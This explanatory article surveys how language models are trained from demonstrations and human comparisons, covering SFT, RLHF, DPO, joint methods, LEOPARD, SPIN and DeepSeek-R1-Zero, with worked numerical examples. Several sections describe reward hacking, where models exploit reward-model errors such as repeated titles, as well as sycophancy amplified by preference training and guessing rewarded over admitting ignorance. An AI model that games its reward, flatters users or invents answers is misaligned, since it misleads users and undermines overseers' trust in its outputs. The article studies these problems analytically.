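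There is also evidence that predicting demonstrations well is different from writing well. When Stiennon and colleagues had people compare pairs of summaries from an RLHF model, the SFT model's probabilities matched people's choices no more than half the time, while the reward model's scores matched them 62% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models got worse at predicting held-out demonstrations after one pass through the data, but that further passes improved people's ratings of the answers. They therefore trained for 16 passes.

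### Facts the model doesn't know

John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT, argued in a 2023 lecture that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. Berkeley News described the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

The technology news site The Decoder illustrates the argument with a question asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. The demonstration correctly answers "Solo". If the model already knows about the film, SFT teaches it to answer from its knowledge. If it doesn't, SFT teaches it to answer anyway, and it may then invent titles for other films. If an annotator instead writes "I don't know" when the model does know, the model learns to withhold information. Annotators usually can't tell what the model knows, and the problem remains when another model writes the demonstrations.

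Reinforcement learning could help because the model practises on its own answers. As an invented example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 2. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

Answering is therefore better than admitting ignorance only if p is above two thirds. The model can learn to answer the kinds of question it usually gets right and admit ignorance on the rest. A summary of one of Schulman's talks in Upcarta's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly says that RLHF can help a model become more truthful and express uncertainty.

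But this works only if annotators notice the wrong answers. If they catch a quarter of them and reward the rest as correct, a wrong answer earns 0.25 points on average, so the model does better by guessing than by admitting ignorance, even if its guesses are never right. Comparisons from people who can't check the facts could therefore make the problem worse.

The reward model can also lack the relevant knowledge. Touvron and colleagues started training their reward models from versions of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. They warn that a mismatch in knowledge could lead the reward model to favour invented answers.

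The available measurements don't test Schulman's argument directly. On tasks such as summarising, where everything should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor RLHF, so this doesn't show what RLHF added. The tasks also supplied the facts, whereas Schulman's argument is about facts the model has to remember. *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works* (2023), a set of notes, cites the InstructGPT study as evidence that RLHF often makes models invent more. A better test would use questions for which researchers had established what the model knew, and compare its answers after SFT with its answers after RLHF.

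### When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, so a language model trained to score well on it will eventually exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarisation models with progressively weaker penalties for diverging from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. People liked the summaries more at first, but with further optimisation they liked them less, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

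The penalty strongly affected how far the model moved. The researchers measured this distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. Halving the penalty coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the distance from 3.8 to 19.0. The paper's samples of over-optimised output come from a model at a distance of 250.

Some of the reward model's errors were easy to find. On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred summaries with "What should I do?" added to the end 66% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter version did so only about a quarter of the time, but it preferred a post's title written twice to the same title written once in 42% of cases.

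Such errors may go unnoticed at first because they rarely affect the result until optimisation is heavy. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the reward model greatly overrates. If the reward model picks the best of 4 answers, the trick will be among them only 0.4% of the time, so it will usually pick a better answer. If it picks the best of 2,000, the trick will be among them 86% of the time, and it will usually pick the trick.

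Better reward models can delay over-optimisation. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when optimising for ROUGE, an automatic word-matching score, than when optimising for the learned reward. Doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and doubling its size added about 1.8 points. These measurements were made on small models in 2020, so they show how over-optimisation happens but not when it would begin in a current model.

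As in the Atari experiments, developers can also keep collecting comparisons as the model changes. Touvron and colleagues did this every week.

### Length, flattery and lost skills

The reward model may also exaggerate preferences that people really have. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 89% of the time, about as often as people did. When an edit made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% to 66% of the time. (The paper gives both figures in different places.)

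Even with an accurate reward model, training can turn people's slight preference into a model's strong tendency. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user's opinion before preference training, and people prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. With λ = 0.1, a model that minimizes the DPO loss will agree with the user in 88% of its answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) is about this kind of flattery, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites it alongside other work on the side effects of training.

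Preference training can also damage skills that the comparisons don't cover. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in further training on the pretraining text, and people liked the answers no less. Llama 2's third RLHF version was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions. It had trained only on answers from the version just before it, and adding the best answers from all the earlier versions solved the problem.

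### Less varied answers

The calculation for flattery also applies to harmless differences in taste. Suppose 60% of people like sad endings and 40% like happy ones. If each person writes stories with the ending they like, SFT teaches the model to write sad endings 60% of the time. If the same people instead compare pairs of stories, and the reference model writes both endings equally often, DPO with λ = 0.1 teaches the model to write sad endings 98% of the time, so the happy endings that 40% of people like almost disappear.

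Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF made answers less varied than SFT did. GX-Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim in the title of a 2026 paper, that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is "designed to mode collapse", meaning to settle on a few kinds of answer. A larger penalty reduces the effect. In the example, λ = 1 leaves the model with sad endings 60% of the time, but it also limits how much the model can improve in other ways.

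Answers can also become less varied when a program checks them, without any human preferences. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines this in reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. A program that marks maths answers right or wrong gives two correct solutions the same reward, so taste can't explain why a model comes to favour one of them. Measurements from this kind of training therefore don't show how much variety is lost by training on human comparisons.

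## Can the two stages be merged, reversed or skipped?

In the usual sequence, a language model trains on demonstrations and then on comparisons, and the reward model learns only from the comparisons. Some researchers think this wastes data, so they train on both kinds at once. Others have moved preferences earlier in training or skipped a stage. Most of these changes affect the order in which the learner uses the data, which needn't be the order in which people supply it. For example, a developer can collect every demonstration first and still train on everything together.

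### Training on both kinds of data together

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, look for a single reward function R that explains both kinds of data. It should maximise

α × log P(demonstrations | π_R) + log P(comparisons | R)

In the first term, π_R is the policy that earns the most reward under R, after a penalty for departing from the starting model. This term is high if a model trained on R would be likely to write the demonstrated answers. The second term comes from the Boltzmann-rational model of a comparison. The number α sets how much the demonstrations count, and setting it to 0 leaves ordinary RLHF.

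Finding π_R exactly for every candidate R would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. The language model trains to score well on the current reward model.
2. The reward model raises the scores of demonstrated answers and lowers those of the language model's own answers. It also raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

Li and colleagues use a small example to show what separate stages waste. Two answers, A and B, are equally good, so an ideal model would give each answer half of the time. The learner has plenty of one kind of data but only ten items of the other, which happen to favour A by six to four.

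| Data | Share of A after separate stages | Share of A after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations split 50–50, 10 comparisons split 6–4 | 60% | 51% |
| 10 demonstrations split 6–4, 100 comparisons split 50–50 | 60% | 51% |

Training in separate stages multiplies the odds from the two sources, so the small, noisy sample has its full effect no matter how much other data there is. Joint training pools the counts, which gives 56 of the 110 items in favour of A.

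But multiplying the odds also has an advantage. Suppose A is better, and people demonstrate it 80% of the time and prefer it 80% of the time. Joint training gives A 80% of the time, while separate stages give it 94% of the time. That is too often for a model meant to match what people do, but an improvement for one meant to do better than its demonstrators.

The example also assumes that a demonstration and a comparison should get equal weight (λ = 1 in the earlier formulas). With λ = 0.1 and an ordinary reward model, training in separate stages would turn the 6–4 split of comparisons in the first row into 98% for A, while joint training would stay at about 50%. In the second row, both methods would give about 60%, because the ten demonstrations would have far more influence than their number suggests.

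Li and colleagues also consider 50 possible answers, of which people demonstrate only 45. If SFT gives the other five a probability of zero, no comparison can raise it, because RLHF multiplies it by a factor that depends on the reward. A real language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but the problem resembles the cold start.

### How much joint training helps

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 demonstrations and two different numbers of comparisons. A separate reward model scored the results, and the table gives averages over three runs.

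| Method | Score with 5,000 comparisons | Score with 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| SFT loss and DPO loss added together | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Joint reward model | 1.17 | 1.19 |

The joint method did better with 5,000 comparisons than RLHF did with 10,000. Doubling the joint method's comparisons barely improved its results, which suggests that the demonstrations supplied much of the same information. But these demonstrations were the preferred answers from a dataset of comparisons, so people had already judged each one better than an alternative. Demonstrations that hadn't been compared with anything might have helped less.

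The simplest way to merge the stages is to add the SFT loss to the DPO loss, since this needs no reward model. It also helps in the earlier example of single-number answers to maths questions, because the combined loss stays high until worked solutions become common. In this experiment, though, it did only slightly better than RLHF with 5,000 comparisons and slightly worse with 10,000. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on an explicit reward model and training on new answers, as Swamy and colleagues' results would suggest.

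The advantage was smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters. The joint method averaged 64.8% on six standard tests, compared with 63.2% for DPO and 59.5% for the starting model. Li and colleagues also report 61.7% for an "RLHF" model, but this was Zephyr, a public model trained with DPO. The six tests mainly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show which model people would prefer.

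The joint reward model picked the better answer 72.6% of the time on a standard benchmark, against 71.2% for one trained only on comparisons. All of the improvement came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on ordinary and difficult chat fell by about a point. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) present the same scores in their tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, but several of them helped develop the method, so this isn't an independent test.

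Li and colleagues also claim that separate stages leave the reward model mismatched to the policy. A reward model trained on old comparisons may give unreliable scores to the new kinds of answer the policy learns to write. To test this, they trained models to write positive film reviews, using 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons. Each reward model then scored its own policy's reviews. The spread of the joint reward model's scores closely matched that of the true scores, while the spread of the RLHF reward model's scores matched poorly.

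This is suggestive, but two sets of scores can have the same spread and still rank individual reviews differently. A reward model trained on comparisons also learns only the differences between scores, so its scores could all be too high by the same amount without affecting the policy. A better check would be how often each reward model correctly ranks pairs of new reviews from its own policy.

Most of the language-model experiments began with a model that had already been through SFT, so they show that demonstrations are still useful in the second stage, but they don't show that the first stage is unnecessary. Stronger evidence that it is unnecessary comes from experiments with three simulated robot bodies. The joint learner did better than RLHF in these experiments, even though it started from random behaviour and RLHF started from a policy that imitated the demonstrations.

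The data in that experiment favoured joint training. For one of the bodies, a hopping robot, the demonstrations averaged about 3,560 points, while even the preferred behaviour in the comparisons averaged about 3,020. A reward model trained only on those comparisons had to extrapolate to expert behaviour, whereas the joint reward model had examples of it. RLHF might have caught up with further comparisons collected as the robot improved, the approach Ibarz and colleagues used in Atari games.

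### One ordering for everything

Brown and colleagues merge demonstrations and preferences by turning all the feedback into comparisons. Their method, LEOPARD, ranks every positive demonstration above everything the agent has done so far. It can also use rankings among the demonstrations, and it can place demonstrations of what to avoid below the agent's behaviour. The result is a partial ordering, in which only some pairs have a known order.

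To fit a reward function, LEOPARD treats each trajectory ξ in the ordering as a choice over everything ranked below it:

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / [exp(βR(ξ)) + Σ exp(βR(ξ′))], summing over every ξ′ ranked below ξ

Suppose there are two demonstrations, one better than the other, and the agent has made two attempts. The better demonstration is treated as a choice from all four trajectories, and the other as a choice from the remaining three. Comparing only these trajectories avoids the impractical sum over every possible trajectory, and the reward function doesn't have to be linear.

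LEOPARD requires the reward function to score every demonstration above the agent's current behaviour. Brown and colleagues explain how requiring this of at least one demonstration, rather than all of them, can go wrong. Suppose the agent currently does A, and people demonstrate both B and the even better C. A reward function can meet the weaker requirement by giving C a very high score, A a middling one and B the lowest. If the agent has to pass through B on the way from A to C, its reward falls as soon as it starts to improve, so it may stay at A. LEOPARD's requirement puts B above A, which gives the agent a path to C.

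Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with other methods on four simulated tasks. One was to train on demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and then on preferences. Another was AILP, an earlier method that combines demonstrations and preferences by making the agent's behaviour hard to tell apart from the demonstrations. The table shows the average true reward at the end of training over 16 runs. For each method other than LEOPARD, it shows the result from the best of several training settings on each task.

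| Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, both kinds of data | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Demonstrations, then preferences | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| AILP, both kinds of data | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

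LEOPARD did far better than the standard sequence on all four tasks, but the comparison favoured it in two ways. LEOPARD received rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods couldn't use. The researchers also set the amount of feedback at what LEOPARD needed to perform moderately well, and the other methods may need more. The Cliff Walking figures leave out some runs with extremely low scores, including two of LEOPARD's 16.

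AILP's poor results show that merging the two stages isn't always better than keeping them separate. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that AILP's imitation and preference losses interfere with each other. LEOPARD avoids some of this interference by expressing all the feedback in the same form.

It is less clear that both kinds of data were needed. LEOPARD scored higher with the mixture than with demonstrations alone on two tasks and lower on the other two, and most of these differences were small relative to the variation between runs. The mixture contained half as many demonstrations as the demonstrations-only test, so comparisons could replace half of the demonstrations without a clear loss. All the feedback was simulated, and the demonstrations came from the best agents in a set of training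 runs, so the experiment did not test whether one kind of data would correct human errors in the other.

LEOPARD's agents started from random behaviour and never imitated the demonstrations directly. On these tasks, a good enough reward function could guide them without a starting policy. But the demonstrations were available from the beginning, while the comparisons arrived in batches as the agents trained, so the people supplying the data would still have demonstrated first.

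### Using a demonstration to interpret a comparison

Gao and colleagues merge demonstrations and comparisons differently. A comparison shows which of two clips is better but not which moments made the difference, so their method uses a demonstration to guess those moments. For each step in a clip, it finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance d between them. The step's weight is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest steps. The clip's reward is the weighted sum of its steps' rewards.

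Suppose a clip has three steps, at distances of 0.2, 1 and 1 from the demonstration. With τ = 0.5, the first step has 71% of the weight and the others have 14% each. If people prefer this clip, the reward model will assign most of the credit to the first step.

Gao and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with one demonstration and 200 comparisons for each. The method had an average success rate of 69%, compared with 42% for a standard reward model trained only on comparisons and 56% for the best of the other preference methods. It had the highest success rate on six tasks. The other methods didn't use the demonstration, so part of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from how the method uses it.

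The method could weight steps wrongly in clips that go wrong at the end. If the arm follows the demonstration closely and then drops the cup, the drop gets the smallest weight because it is the step least like the demonstration, even though it is probably why the person rejected the clip.

The robots learned from a fixed collection of earlier behaviour, so they didn't need demonstrations to produce something worth comparing. The demonstration also doesn't have to come first, because the method can calculate the weights after people have made all the comparisons.

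### When the second stage erases the first

Another objection to separate stages is that the model may forget what it learned from the demonstrations. Fernando and colleagues argued in 2024 that training on demonstrations and then on preferences can strike a worse balance between the two than training on both throughout. They proposed alternating between the two kinds of data so that neither is absent for long.

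A model with a single adjustable number θ shows the problem. Suppose the loss on demonstrations is θ², which is lowest at 0, and the loss on comparisons is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Training on demonstrations moves θ to 0, and training on comparisons then moves it to 1, where it would have ended up without the demonstrations. The total loss there is 1. Training on both together moves θ to 0.5, where the total loss is 0.5.

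The standard process already includes some protection, since RLHF and DPO penalise departures from the SFT model. If the second stage adds a penalty of θ² in this example, it also stops at 0.5. So a suitable penalty can give the same result as joint training, at least in simple cases. But the penalty preserves the SFT model's behaviour, including its mistakes, whereas joint training keeps using the demonstrations themselves.

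Brown and colleagues' results may include an example of forgetting. Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations alone did better on every task than the sequence that added preferences. But the sequence had half as many demonstrations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of having fewer demonstrations.

Forgetting is another reason for the usual order, separate from those about information and a starting policy. Where the two kinds of data disagree, the model tends to follow the data from the last stage, so the more trustworthy data should come last. In an earlier example, one in ten demonstrated summaries contained an invented detail, and preference training reduced the model's own rate to 1.2%. If the developer reversed the order and trained fully on the demonstrations last, the rate would return to 10%.

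### Preferences during pretraining

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues introduced preferences much earlier, during pretraining. They scored the training text automatically for problems such as toxic language. In the version that worked best, each passage was tagged as good or bad, and the finished model wrote its answers after a "good" tag. This reduced unwanted text more than ordinary pretraining followed by correction.

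Suppose 50 of 1,000 passages are toxic, and the scoring program catches 45 of them without flagging any others. A model that learns to reproduce all the text will be toxic 5% of the time. Only 5 of the 955 passages tagged as good are toxic, so a model that writes like those passages will be toxic about 0.5% of the time. This model also trains on the flagged passages, so it can still learn facts and grammar from them, unlike a model trained only on the passages that pass the filter.

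Scoring the pretraining text by preference reverses the usual order, because the scores come before any demonstrations of how to answer a request. It works without a competent starting policy because people wrote the text, which already contains good and bad behaviour. However, the scores came from programs and covered properties that a program can detect. Asking people to judge enough pretraining text would cost far more than collecting comparisons later, and training on toxicity tags doesn't teach a model to follow instructions.

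In 2021, Askell and colleagues found a way to use preferences early without changing the rest of the sequence. Before training a reward model on human comparisons, they trained it on existing public rankings, such as votes on answers at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The reward model then needed fewer of the more expensive comparisons to reach a given accuracy.

Here both stages use preferences, and the broad, easily collected data comes before the narrow, targeted data. The order theorem supports this pattern if the learner chooses its later questions, because the public votes are fixed in advance. Public votes contain errors, since people may vote for an answer because it is early, funny or confident. Enough later comparisons can correct these errors.

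### Training without demonstrations

The best-known case of skipping SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek applied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, directly to a pretrained model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Programs supplied the rewards by checking whether an answer was correct and in the right format. Zeng and colleagues describe one reproduction of this kind of training in which the model earns 1 point for the right format and loses 1 for the wrong one. It earns 2 points for a correct answer, loses 1.5 for an incorrect one and loses 2 if the answer is missing or the program can't read it.

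The experiment therefore shows that a model can sometimes be trained without first learning from demonstrations. It provides no evidence about whether human preferences can replace demonstrations, because no humans compared the model's answers.

The starting accuracy helps explain why skipping SFT worked. If a model answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will be correct, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. Accuracy varies widely between questions, so the chance is much lower on the hardest ones. The pretrained model had also read a lot of worked mathematics, so it had seen examples of good behaviour even without SFT.

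DeepSeek-R1-Zero had poor language skills and tended to mix languages within an answer. The rules described above don't discourage this, because a correct answer in the right format earns 3 points whether the reasoning is in clear English or switches between English and Chinese mid-sentence.

For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company put back a small first stage of SFT, with thousands of long, readable example solutions. According to Zeng and colleagues, later stages also used SFT and preference-based learning to improve the model's language. Although the model could already solve many of the problems, the demonstrations were useful because they covered a quality that the automatic checks didn't measure.

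So a developer might skip demonstrations only if a program can check everything that matters about the answer, or if the pretrained model already answers in an acceptable style. Neither is usually true of a broad assistant, and developers have not generally dropped SFT. Zeng and colleagues' 2026 tutorial still presents SFT followed by RLHF as the standard process, and Rufus-Air, the openly published process described earlier, used millions of SFT examples.

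### Making comparisons out of demonstrations

A developer can also build comparisons from demonstrations instead of collecting them from people. SPIN, introduced earlier, applies a DPO-style loss to pairs in which the demonstration is treated as better than the model's own answer. Zeng and colleagues describe a related method that first trains a reward model on such pairs, then uses it to improve the language model. Both methods repeat the process with new answers from the improved model.

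This is meant to get more out of the demonstrations than copying them does. An imitator trains on situations that the expert reached, so a mistake may take it somewhere the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers. On average, it spends about half a step off course in a 10-step task and about 37 steps in a 100-step task, roughly a 70-fold increase. Zeng and colleagues note that the theoretical limit on an imitator's loss grows with the square of the task's length. A learner that also trains on its own output can learn that its mistakes are worse than what the expert did.

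Both methods were tested on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT on the same demonstrations. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model marks out of 10.

| Training after SFT | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.29 |
| Separate reward model, one round | 6.33 |
| Separate reward model, two rounds | 6.60 |

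The model could still learn from demonstrations it had already trained on, which supports the claim that SFT alone leaves some of their information unused. But SPIN's score fell sharply in the second round.

One possible cause is a weakness that SPIN shares with DPO. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the reference model writes two answers equally often and never writes a third, and the only comparison ranks the first above the second. DPO reaches its lowest loss whenever the model stops writing the second answer, even if it then writes the third almost every time. RLHF would train the model to write the first. A separate reward model scores the model's new answers and can give strange ones low scores, though this doesn't guarantee good results.

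All these methods assume that the demonstration is better than the model's answer. Zeng and colleagues consider this reasonable if the expert data are of high quality. It was fairly safe in their experiment, because a more capable model from OpenAI had written the demonstrations. It becomes less safe as the model being trained improves. Suppose the demonstrations average 60 out of 100 and the model's answers average 65, both with a standard deviation of 10. The model's answer is then better, and the automatic label wrong, in 64% of pairs. LEOPARD has the same weakness, because it ranks demonstrations above even the agent's future behaviour.

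The automatic comparisons also stop providing direction once the model writes just like the demonstrators. Its answers are then as good as theirs on average, so raising the scores of demonstrated answers and lowering those of the model's answers has no overall effect on the reward model. Automatic comparisons can therefore help a model catch up with its demonstrators, but to do better than them it needs judgements from people or from a program that can check its answers.
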